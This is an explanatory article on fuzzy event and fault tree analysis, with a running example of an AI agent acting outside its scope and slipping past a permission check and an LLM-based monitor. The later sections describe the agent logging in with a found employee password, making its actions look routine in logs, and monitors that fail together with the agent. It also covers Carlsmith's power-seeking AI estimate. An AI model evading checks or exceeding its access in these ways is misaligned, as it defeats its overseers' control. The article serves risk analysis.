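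Abdelgawad's thesis illustrates when to take the minimum and when to multiply. It takes the minimum when applying if-then rules, such as one under which Y is very low if X1 and X2 are both low. In one example, the inputs fit a rule's two conditions to degrees 0.57 and 0.86, so the rule applies to degree 0.57. These degrees measure how well a known situation fits two descriptions. To calculate the probability that several independent failures occur together, the thesis multiplies their probabilities.

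Abdelgawad also lists the product and a third operation, max(a + b − 1, 0), as alternatives to the minimum. In the if-then rule, the product would give 0.49 and the third operation 0.43, so the choice matters little. For the typical values of A and B in the agent example, the third operation gives 0, which would mean the agent never gets past the permission check.

The calculations in the table below answer different questions about the same four steps.

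| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy multiplication | 0.0003 to 0.028, peak at 0.003 | Which chain probabilities are compatible with the experts' words, and how well does each fit? |
| Simulation with independent draws | Average of 0.0045 | What probability of harm should the company expect, if the triangles describe how likely each value is and the errors are unrelated? |
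| Minimum of the typical values | 0.1 | If the four numbers were grades, how well would a case fit the description it fits worst? |

A company that expects 1,000 deployments and wants to budget for harm needs an expected probability, which only the simulation provides. Nobody has said how likely each value in the fuzzy range is, so its centre of gravity, 0.009, is not an expected probability and does not predict nine harmful outcomes.

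### From fuzzy fault trees to a nuclear event tree

Researchers applied fuzzy calculation to fault trees before event trees. Tanaka, Fan, Lai and Toguchi introduced the method in *Fault-tree analysis by fuzzy probability* (1983). They described component failures with trapezoidal fuzzy numbers, used the extension principle to calculate the failure of the whole system, and approximated each product by another trapezoid. Later researchers turned experts' verbal ratings into fuzzy numbers and replaced the approximate products with calculations on alpha-cuts. Kenarangui applied fuzzy probabilities to event trees in 1991.

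A decade later, Huang, Chen and Wang extended the method to human error in *A fuzzy set approach for event tree analysis* (2001). They wanted an easy way to assess operators' mistakes and include them in an event tree, and demonstrated it on a nuclear power plant. *Overcoming the Uncertainty in a Research Reactor LOCA in Level-1 PSA* (Mohsendokht and Hashemi-Tilehnoee, 2020) identifies the case as an anticipated transient without scram at Taiwan's nuclear power plant II. In such an accident, the reactor's emergency shutdown (the scram) fails after a disturbance that the designers expected to happen occasionally.

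Mohsendokht and Hashemi-Tilehnoee also set out the procedure, using a sample tree from the 2001 paper:

1. Choose the initiating event and draw the tree, with a success and a failure branch for each response.
2. Turn the frequency of the initiating event into a triangle, for example with an error factor.
3. Give each response a fuzzy failure probability P and a success probability 1 − P, and multiply along every path.
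4. Add up the fuzzy frequencies of all the paths that end in a core melt.
5. Defuzzify the total.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the initiating event occurs about once in 10,000 years. With an error factor of 2, its yearly frequency is (0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002). The operators must then complete two actions, and the core melts unless both succeed. Experts rate the first action's probability of failure as "very low", (0.05, 0.1, 0.2), and the second's as "low", (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), whether or not the first succeeds.

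| Path to a core melt | Calculation | Most typical | Range at alpha 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first action fails | P1 × (1 − P2) | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Only the second action fails | (1 − P1) × P2 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Both actions fail | P1 × P2 | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.08 |
| Sum of the three rows | | 0.28 | 0.115 to 0.64 |

Multiplying the typical sum by the typical frequency gives 0.000028 core melts per year, or about one every 36,000 years. The upper end is 0.64 × 0.0002, or 0.000128 per year.

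That upper end is too high because the range for "only the second action fails" reaches 0.38 when P1 is 0.05, while the other two rows reach their upper ends when P1 is 0.2. The analyst can avoid this conflict by calculating the probability of core melt in one step, as 1 − (1 − P1) × (1 − P2). This formula contains each probability only once and gives 0.145 to 0.52, so the highest yearly frequency is 0.000104.

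Following the fourth step literally may therefore overstate the uncertainty when paths share inputs. Most of the extra width is at the upper end, so it also raises the centre of gravity and thus the final figure.

### What the newer work made exact

By the 2020s there were many case studies of fuzzy fault trees. But Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024) wrote in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* that none of the earlier approaches they knew of had rigorously defined the quantity analysts were calculating. Two teams could use different shortcuts on the same tree and get different fuzzy numbers, with no agreed standard to show which was correct.

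Their definition takes the ordinary formula for the system's probability of failure, which depends on the probabilities of all the basic events (the causes at the bottom of the tree), and applies the extension principle to the whole formula at once. Each basic event's probability has only one value in any combination, so conflicts like the one over P1 can't occur.

The direct calculation is slow for a large tree, so analysts prefer to work from the bottom up. They multiply the inputs at each AND gate and use 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q) at each OR gate with two inputs. The 2024 paper showed that this gives exactly the defined result if every event feeds into only one gate. Computing time is proportional to the total number of gates and events multiplied by the number of alpha-cuts.

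The bottom-up method gives the wrong probability when one event feeds into several gates. Suppose the permission check and monitoring each fail if either their own software or a shared login service fails, and each of these three basic events has a probability of 0.1. Working upwards, the analyst finds that each safeguard fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and that both fail with probability 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036. But a login failure disables both safeguards at once, so the correct probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109, about three times as high.

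Fuzziness does not cause this error, which also occurs with ordinary probabilities. The standard remedy there is to convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, which branches on one event at a time according to whether it has occurred. The obvious next step was to put fuzzy numbers into the same diagram.

The 2024 paper includes a counterexample that rules this out. Adapted to the login service, it has each safeguard's own software fail with probability 0.5 and the login service fail with probability either 0 or 1, each with grade 1. The probability that both safeguards fail is then 0.25 if the login service never fails and 1 if it always does. The fuzzy diagram gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all with grade 1. The values 0.5 and 0.75 are false, and they arise because the login service appears on two branches of the diagram and the calculation can use a failure probability of 0 on one branch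 and 1 on the other.

The algebraic reason is that rearranging a formula can change a fuzzy result. For ordinary numbers, x × (y + z) equals x × y + x × z, and the proof that the diagram works relies on this rule. The rule doesn't hold for fuzzy numbers, because the second expression uses x twice. In 2024 the three researchers left trees with shared events as an open problem.

The 2025 paper solved it by keeping fuzzy numbers out of the diagram. At each alpha level, the analyst runs an ordinary algorithm twice, once with every basic event at its lower end and once with every event at its upper end. The two results are the ends of the system's alpha-cut. Each run uses a single value for the login service, so the false combinations cannot occur. If the login service has the fuzzy probability (0.05, 0.1, 0.2) and the two software faults stay at 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail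 ranges from about 0.06 to about 0.21 at alpha 0.

Two runs are enough because ordinary fault trees are coherent, meaning that the failure of a component never makes the system less likely to fail. The system's probability of failure is therefore lowest when every basic event's probability is at the lower end of its interval, and highest when every one is at the upper end. The theorem also requires each alpha-cut to be an unbroken interval, as it is for triangular and trapezoidal fuzzy numbers, and assumes that the basic events are independent.

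With ten alpha-cuts, the method takes 20 ordinary calculations. Dang, Peterseim and colleagues tested it on 125 randomly generated fault trees with an average of 239 nodes, using triangles that extended 20% to either side of each probability. Each tree took less than three seconds to calculate. The test measured speed, so it isn't evidence that fuzzy estimates match real failure rates.

An event tree needs more care because it also has success branches. In the agent example, the path to harm behaves like a coherent system, since raising A, B, C or D always raises the probability of harm. But the path on which monitoring catches the action becomes less likely as C rises, so its lowest probability comes from combining the lower ends of A and B with the upper end of C. This gives the 0.0025 in the earlier table.

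For some questions, even swapping the ends is not enough, and the analyst has to try every combination of them. Suppose the company has two independent backups, each with a failure probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and wants to know how likely it is that exactly one fails. With both at 0.3, the answer is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. With both at 0.7, it is also 0.42, so an analyst who ran only these two cases would see no uncertainty. If one backup is at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, the answer is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. The correct range, from all four combinations, is therefore 0.42 to 0.58.

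## When steps depend on each other or branches are missing

Multiplying 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives the right probability for the agent example only under certain conditions, which also apply to fuzzy multiplication. Each expert must estimate the probability that a step fails given that every earlier step has failed, and must know about any cause that several steps share. All the experts must mean the same event by each label, and the tree must contain every route to harm.

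### What can go wrong from A to D

Suppose monitoring misses 10% of all out-of-scope actions but 30% of those that get past the permission check. An expert who looks up the general rate will enter 0.1 for C, and the chain's estimated probability will be 0.001 instead of 0.003.

Even a careful expert can allow only for the shared causes she knows about. She may spot a shared login service but miss that the permission check and monitoring both rely on the same list of sensitive tables. Suppose 10% of out-of-scope actions involve a table missing from that list, and that both safeguards fail on those actions but fail independently on the rest. If their overall failure rates are still 0.2 and 0.3, they fail together on about 12% of out-of-scope actions, not the 6% that independence would give. The chain's probability is then about 0.006, twice the estimate.

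Labels cause errors when experts on different steps have different events in mind. One expert may count every out-of-scope action under A, including harmless reads, while the others consider only deletions. If one in ten out-of-scope actions is a deletion, the probability of A should be 0.01, and the chain's probability is 0.0003, a tenth of the estimate.

The tree also leaves out harm in the 90% of deployments where the agent stays within its scope. For example, an agent with permission to email customers could send one customer's records to another. If 1% of these deployments ended in harm, they would add 0.009 to the probability of harm, bringing the total to 0.012, four times the figure for the chain.

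### The Fréchet bounds

Experts often find it easier to rate each step by itself. If the four figures are unconditional, then out of 1,000 deployments, the agent exceeds its scope in 100, the permission check would let such an action through in 200, monitoring would miss it in 300, and nobody could reverse the damage in time in 500. Harm requires all four, so its probability depends on how many deployments fall into all four groups.

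The four groups can share at most 100 deployments, because the smallest group has only 100 members. They share all 100 if the smallest group lies entirely inside the other three, for instance because the agent strays mostly at badly run sites where every safeguard is weak. They may also share none, because if the company monitors most closely wherever the permission check is weak, the 200 deployments with a weak check could all be among the 700 with effective monitoring.

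Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n steps with unconditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

highest probability of the chain = the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

lowest probability of the chain = p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative

The chain breaks if at least one step does not fail. The probability of this is at most the sum of the steps' separate probabilities of not failing, which is n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives the formula for the lower bound. In the agent example the result is 1.1 − 3 = −1.9, so the lower bound is 0. The bound is useful only when failures are likely. For example, four steps that each fail with probability 0.9 all fail with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

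The chain from A to D can therefore have any probability from 0 to 0.1, and the minimum rule gives the upper limit. Assuming independence gives 0.003, which may understate the risk by a factor of up to 33.

Conditional answers narrow this range. If the experts rate each of the three safeguards for out-of-scope actions only, but without considering whether the other safeguards have failed, all three fail together on at most 20% of those actions. The chain's probability is then at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If every answer is conditional on all the earlier failures, the range narrows to a single value, 0.003.

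### Why wider fuzzy numbers do not help

The fuzzy numbers do not allow for dependence between failures, even though the chain's outer range, 0.0003 to 0.028, is wide. If the failures always coincided, the correct value would be 0.1, which lies outside that range and has grade 0.

The width of a triangle reflects how unsure an expert is about one step's failure rate, not whether the failures happen in the same deployments. If the company measured all four unconditional rates exactly, the triangles would shrink to points and their product would be exactly 0.003, but the true probability of all four failures happening together could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Fuzzy multiplication treats the failures as independent even at the upper end of every triangle.

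Widening the triangles would not solve the problem either. The analyst would have to raise all four upper ends by more than a third just to get the chain's range to reach 0.1, and would then misreport what the experts believe about each step. Applying the Fréchet bounds at each alpha level is sounder. It gives ranges of 0 to 0.1 at alpha 1 and 0 to 0.2 at alpha 0, which are correct but of little use for planning.

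### Rating dependence in words

Ferdous and colleagues ask experts to rate the dependence between steps as well as the steps themselves. They convert the rating into a dependency coefficient, Cd, from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect dependence. For two events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability of both is

[1 − (1 − Cd) × (1 − p₁)] × p₂

When Cd is 0, the bracket equals p₁ and the formula is ordinary multiplication. When Cd is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the result is p₂. For values in between, the coefficient raises the first event's probability part of the way towards 1.

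In the agent example, the analyst can use the path so far as p₂ and each new step as p₁. If Cd is 0.5 at every step, the bracket is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for B, 0.65 for C and 0.75 for D. The chain's probability is then 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.029. The table gives the same calculation for each of the scale's six terms.

| Dependence | Cd | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.003 |
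| Very weak | 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Weak | 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.007 to 0.029 |
| Strong | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.025 to 0.073 |
| Very strong | 0.8 to 0.995 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.1 |

Even "weak" dependence multiplies the estimate by two to ten. If the analyst also uses the experts' triangular fuzzy numbers for the four steps and treats the middle of the "weak" range as typical, the chain's fuzzy number changes from (0.0003, 0.003, 0.028) to (0.0015, 0.016, 0.089).

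The formula works only if p₂ is the probability of the rarer event, because two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The gas-release example in the same paper breaks this rule. Ferdous and colleagues report about 61 explosions per million years under perfect dependence, ten times their figure for independence, and conclude that dependence is important. But 68 releases per million years, with an explosion probability of about 0.1, could produce at most about 7 explosions, or about 10 at the top of their fuzzy range. The 61 is the frequency of ignition (0.9 × 68), so almost all of the increase comes from entering the two events in the wrong order.

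The coefficient is also meant for unconditional answers. If an expert has already rated monitoring for actions that got past the permission check, adding a coefficient counts the same dependence twice. Because Ferdous and colleagues consider only positive dependence, their scale cannot represent a company that monitors most closely where its permission check is weakest.

### When an agent and its monitor make the same mistakes

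Positive dependence is likely in AI systems. If a language model monitors the agent, a hidden instruction in a document may mislead both. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It also warns of conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently.

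Capabilities are linked too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Similarly, an agent clever enough to get past the permission check may also be able to make its action look routine in the log.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same errors. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong options at random would have given 13% and 33%.

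Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. Using a monitor from a different company may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them, and more accurate models may share more of their remaining errors.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. A grading model accepted a wrong answer if it had made the same mistake itself, so it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. A monitor could approve an agent's wrong action for the same reason.

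These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, but estimating the risk of a failure chain requires the probability that the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to measuring this. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

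For k judges with an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel.

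*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that models used as judges share training data, model families and later training, so analysts can't assume their errors are independent.

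A correlation like Kohli's would change the agent example considerably. Suppose both the permission check and the monitor are language models with unconditional failure rates of 0.2 and 0.3 on out-of-scope actions. The probability that both fail is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.39 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.13

If the two safeguards failed independently, the figure would be 0.06. The monitor therefore misses about 66% of the actions that get past the check, rather than 30%, and the chain's probability rises from 0.003 to about 0.0066. This corresponds to a dependency coefficient of about 0.5. The calculation is only an illustration, because judging sentences is a different task from spotting unauthorised deletions. A company could measure the correlation between its own safeguards by running both on the same test actions.

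### Conditional questions instead of correlations

Asking about every pair of steps soon becomes impractical. A model with n parameters has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so the four steps of the agent example have six. Jackson and colleagues note that ten parameters have 45. They report that most current AI risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Modelling the dependence explicitly can also add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including it.

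For a single chain, analysts can avoid this problem by asking how likely each step is given the steps before it, because they then don't need correlations. A full event tree also requires answers for its other paths. When many steps share causes, analysts may prefer a Bayesian network, as Yazdi and Kabir do.

An expert asked "How often does monitoring fail?" is likely to give the general rate. An analyst could instead ask her to picture 20 out-of-scope actions that have already got past the permission check, and to estimate how many of them monitoring would miss. She should also consider what she can infer from those 20 cases about the agent and the check. If her answer matches the general rate and she can't explain why, she has probably not taken into account that the actions had already passed the check.

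### The multiple-stage objection

Conditional questions are also central to a dispute about whether long chains produce estimates that are too low. In a post on *the multiple stage fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

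Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably estimated the later stages using his original view of Trump. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a forecaster considering a later stage must assume every earlier stage succeeded. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than he first seemed, so the forecaster should raise the estimate of his chance at the next stage.

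Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*, the market's figure implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the convention. Such numbers can look overconfident when written down separately. A forecaster who never goes above 80% will give an outcome with ten necessary stages a probability of at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even if each stage is almost certain once the previous one has happened.

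A linguistic scale can build in this bias. The highest term on the agent example's scale, "high", has a typical value of 0.8. If experts choose it for ten steps that are each 99% likely given the earlier ones, the typical value for the chain is 0.11, while the correct probability is about 0.90.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is a good test of the objection because he used conditional probabilities throughout. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he divided the argument into six premises.

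| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems with advanced capabilities that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with serious effects | 65% |
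| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably raise it by a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all the premises. He later increased his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The increase is consistent with the objection, but it doesn't show that the original method was biased. New evidence about AI progress could have had the same effect, and there is no outcome to check either estimate against. The revision does show that the result can double after changes to the individual answers that few readers would notice much. Raising the six figures to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75%, 45% and 97%, for example, would double the result to about 10%.

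Dividing the argument differently might also change the answer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as related but not identical claims, and treats an AI system's awareness that it is an AI system as a separate precondition. In principle, the number of steps does not affect the true probability of the final outcome. If experts give noticeably different totals for a short and a long version of the same chain, at least one set of estimates is wrong.

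Defenders of the method reply that the multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the inputs or from the claim that every stage is necessary. Long chains of events are also often improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low probability in advance, and calls the fallacy "purported". One surprising nomination is weak evidence of how staged forecasts perform in general.

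Experts who avoid extreme numbers can also make an estimate too high. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, and a cautious expert puts each failure at 5%, she overstates the probability that all three fail by a factor of 125,000. Splitting a story into stages therefore lowers the estimate mainly when the true conditional probabilities are high. An analyst can test for this by asking experts to estimate the probability of the whole chain directly, then comparing it with the product of their estimates for each step. A large gap doesn't show which figure is right, but it gives the experts a reason to recheck the individual steps.

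### Routes that are not in the tree

Leaving out a route to harm makes the total too low even when every number in the tree is correct. Suppose an agent finds an employee's password and logs in as that person, so its actions never go through the agent's permission check. If this causes harm in 0.002 of deployments and the tree contains only the chain from A to D, the company will report 0.003 when the total is 0.005.

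Jackson and colleagues conclude that many AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Such results can still help a company compare safeguards, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe enough. No objective test can establish whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. However, if an analyst overestimates the risk from the routes included in the tree, the total can exceed the true risk.

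The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that adding routes can produce the opposite error. If an expert lists ten routes and gives each a 5% chance because 5% seems suitably small, the total is 50% if the routes exclude one another and about 40% if they are independent. If the true figure for each exclusive route is 0.1%, the total should be 1%. Overlap causes a further error, because adding two routes counts a deployment twice if the agent both uses a stolen password and gets past the permission check.

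Adding a branch for "harm by any other route", with its own probability and a stated reason, can partly correct for missing branches. Carlsmith's percentage point or two served this purpose, although he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". Incident records can provide a better figure. If a company investigates ten harmful incidents and finds that four followed none of the paths in its tree, the listed paths account for about 60% of harmful incidents. A correct estimate of 0.003 for those paths would then imply a total of about 0.005, provided the company detects both kinds of incident equally well.

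## The case for probability alone, and tests against recorded failures

Allowing for dependence and missing branches improves an event tree, but it doesn't settle whether the inputs should be fuzzy numbers. The statistician Dennis Lindley thought they should not be. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he argued that probability, understood as a degree of belief, is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He claimed that it could do anything that fuzzy logic or other alternatives could do, and do it better. In *The philosophy of statistics* (2000), he summarised many demonstrations that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability.

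Peter Cheeseman made a similar case for artificial intelligence. He concluded that a machine meant to draw inferences as people do must use the basic equations of probability, according to a commentary by Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel published with *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan and colleagues, 1994). These claims need a reason why degrees of belief must follow those equations, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave two.

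### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti's first argument treats a degree of belief as a price. Suppose an action has got past the permission check, and the engineer gives 0.3 to "monitoring misses it" and 0.6 to "monitoring catches it". The argument assumes that she will buy or sell, for €30, a ticket that pays €100 if monitoring misses the action, and, for €60, a ticket that pays €100 if monitoring catches it. A colleague buys both tickets from her for €90. One of them must win, so she pays out €100 and loses €10. If her numbers had added up to more than 1, he could have sold her the tickets instead, and she would again have lost money. She avoids a sure loss only if her numbers add up to exactly 1. Similar combinations of bets show that she must also follow the other rules of probability, including multiplication along a path.

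The minimum rule for grades fails this test. If "monitoring misses it" has the value 0.3, the rule also gives 0.3 to "monitoring misses it and does not miss it". The engineer would then pay €30 for a ticket that can never win.

The argument has three premises: a degree of belief fixes one price at which a person will either buy or sell, she will accept any combination of such trades, and it is irrational to accept a certain loss. Critics mostly reject the first. Someone with little evidence might pay no more than €20 for the "miss" ticket and sell it for no less than €50, the two ends of "fairly low". Her limits for the "catch" ticket would be €50 and €80. The colleague would have to pay her at least €130 for both tickets, which together return €100. If he sold her both, he would receive at most €70 and owe her €100. Neither deal gives him a certain profit. Her limits must still be consistent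 with each other, but they don't have to reduce to a single probability.

### A penalty for inaccuracy

The second argument replaces bets with a score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between the stated number and the outcome. Forecasters call this the Brier score, and lower is better. The table compares the total score for the engineer's two numbers with the total for a pair that adds up to 1.

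| Numbers for miss and catch | Score if monitoring misses | Score if monitoring catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 |

The second pair scores better in both cases, so the engineer could improve her score without learning anything about monitoring. For any set of numbers that breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that scores better in every case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note that de Finetti's two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence, and give conditions under which other scoring rules could replace the squared one.

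Lindley extended the argument in 1982 to a much wider class of penalties. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers restate his result in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (1991). If no other set of numbers would receive a lower penalty in every outcome, a fixed formula must convert the numbers given into probabilities. The numbers may be on another scale, such as the square root of each probability. Lindley concluded that Zadeh's possibility measures fail this test.

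Goodman and colleagues reply that large classes of measures used in fuzzy logic pass the test, and that possibility measures are limits of measures that pass. To illustrate the limit, suppose two exclusive events have the values 0.6 and 0.4, and the value of "one or the other" is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.72. With tenth powers and tenth roots, the result is 0.601. As the power rises, the result approaches 0.6, the larger of the two values, which is what the rule for possibility gives. But at every finite power, raising the values to that power recovers ordinary probabilities.

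This is a modest defence of fuzzy measures, because a formula can still turn those that pass into probabilities. Goodman and colleagues' more damaging objection is that Lindley's result depends on adding up the penalties for separate events. Under some other ways of combining the penalties, a set of numbers can pass even though no formula turns it into probabilities.

Philosophers have questioned other premises. Pruss's *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* discusses propriety, the condition that a person whose beliefs are probabilities never expects other numbers to score better than her own. John Norton objects in *Scoring rules* that the premises of such proofs already contain the necessity of probability. Someone who doubts that beliefs must be probabilities has little reason to accept only penalties that suit probabilities.

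Both of de Finetti's arguments also assume that every event turns out to be either true or false. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends Lindley's version to several non-classical logics, but their truth values are still only 0 and 1. Vague events don't fit this assumption. For example, nobody can settle a bet on "serious harm" if losing 1,000 records is serious only to degree 0.6. This is why Zadeh regarded the two theories as complementary.

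A defender of probability can answer that the company should choose a threshold, which it needs anyway to count incidents. Zadeh's point also helps little with a well-defined step such as "monitoring raises no alert within an hour", where only the probability is uncertain.

### Elkan's two truth values

The computer scientist Charles Elkan objected to fuzzy logic itself. He applied Zadeh's three rules for grades (the smaller for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the grade for "not") to degrees of truth, and added a fourth rule that logically equivalent statements have the same degree.

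Classical logic treats the following two statements as equivalent, because both are ways of writing "if A, then B":

not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B)

Suppose A is "the incident was a loss of control", with degree 0.2, and B is "the incident was serious", with degree 0.4. The first statement has degree 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8, and the second has degree max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. The results differ, so these degrees break the fourth rule.

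The same conflict arises whenever A's degree is below B's and B's is below 0.5. Elkan repeated the comparison for the seven other if-then statements that combine A, B and their negations, and found that B's degree must equal either A's or 1 minus A's. Since this holds for any pair of statements, the system can have only two truth values.

The proof is valid, so the dispute is about the fourth rule. In a reply published with Elkan's article, Dubois, Prade and the medical statistician Philippe Smets reject the equivalence he assumed. Under the first three rules, the second statement can be rewritten as

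(not A or B) and (B or not B)

The last bracket is the law of excluded middle, which requires every statement to be either true or false. Fuzzy logic is deliberately designed without this law. In the example, "serious or not serious" has a degree of only 0.6, which lowers the second statement's degree from 0.8. The three researchers add that nobody in the fuzzy-set literature had seriously proposed the fourth rule in such a strong form.

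Elkan acknowledged that the collapse disappears if logicians accept only the equivalences that follow from the first three rules, but thought this left too little room for reasoning. Trillas and Alsina (2001) found in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* that a fuzzy theory can keep the equivalence Elkan used if it gives up De Morgan's laws, which link "and" to "or" through negation. Serchuk also rejected the paradox in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, but argued that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to show why fuzzy logic is a suitable model of uncertainty.

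deSilva and Attikiouzel illustrate that remaining problem with a plane crash. Nobody knows whether a passenger survived, so a fuzzy reasoner gives "he is alive" the degree 0.5. It must then give 0.5 to "he is dead" and to "he is both alive and dead", although the last statement is impossible. The answer of Dubois, Prade and Smets is that degrees of truth are the wrong tool here. The passenger is either alive or dead, and the reasoner lacks information. Possibility theory gives "alive" and "dead" a possibility of 1 each, and "both" a possibility of 0.

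Elkan's collapse does not affect a fuzzy event tree that multiplies probabilities, because such a tree never gives an event like "monitoring misses the action" a degree of truth. The collapse would affect an analyst who graded each step, combined the grades with the minimum rule and then rearranged the result as if classical logic applied.

### What would show that a grade is wrong

Roger Cooke, who developed the method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions, asks for an operational definition of any number that expresses uncertainty, meaning a description of what someone would have to observe to show that the number is wrong. A probability of 0.3 has such a definition, because the analyst can offer the engineer bets and see which she accepts, and can later compare her figure with the share of actions that monitoring missed.

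If the analyst simply drew the triangle for "low", the grade of 0.5 that it gives to the probability 0.15 has no such definition. A colleague who drew the triangle with a grade of 0.8 there would not disagree with the analyst about anything observable. Experiments in which people match words to spinners partly answer this objection, because they can show that a grade misdescribes how people use a word, but they cannot show whether the permission check fails as often as the expert thinks.

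A better answer reads the fuzzy number as a family of nested intervals around one unknown probability. If possibility is an upper bound on probability, the values outside an alpha-cut have a total probability of at most alpha. The expert is then claiming a confidence of at least 1 − alpha that the interval contains the true failure rate. For "low", (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), this gives:

| Alpha | Interval | Confidence of at least |
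|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.38 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 100% |

Observations can now show that her estimates are wrong. Suppose she calls 20 steps "low", and tests later put the true rate of eight of them outside 0.11 to 0.38. She should have expected to miss no more than two, so her intervals were too narrow. This test meets Cooke's demand if she accepted the confidence levels when she chose the word. If she only ticked "low" on a questionnaire and the analyst added the levels afterwards, the eight misses might be the analyst's fault.

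The interval reading also avoids Elkan's collapse, since each event is simply true or false. It avoids a guaranteed loss at betting too, because the expert has separate buying and selling prices. It answers the scoring argument less well, because an expert who gives an interval avoids a bad Brier score only by not naming the single number that the score requires.

Lindley's challenge also remains. An analyst can describe an uncertain failure rate with an ordinary probability distribution, as the Monte Carlo simulation did for the agent example, and get both an interval and an expected value. The usual reply is that specifying a distribution takes more detail than the expert has. She may be 90% sure that the rate lies in an interval but have no view about which values inside it are more likely.

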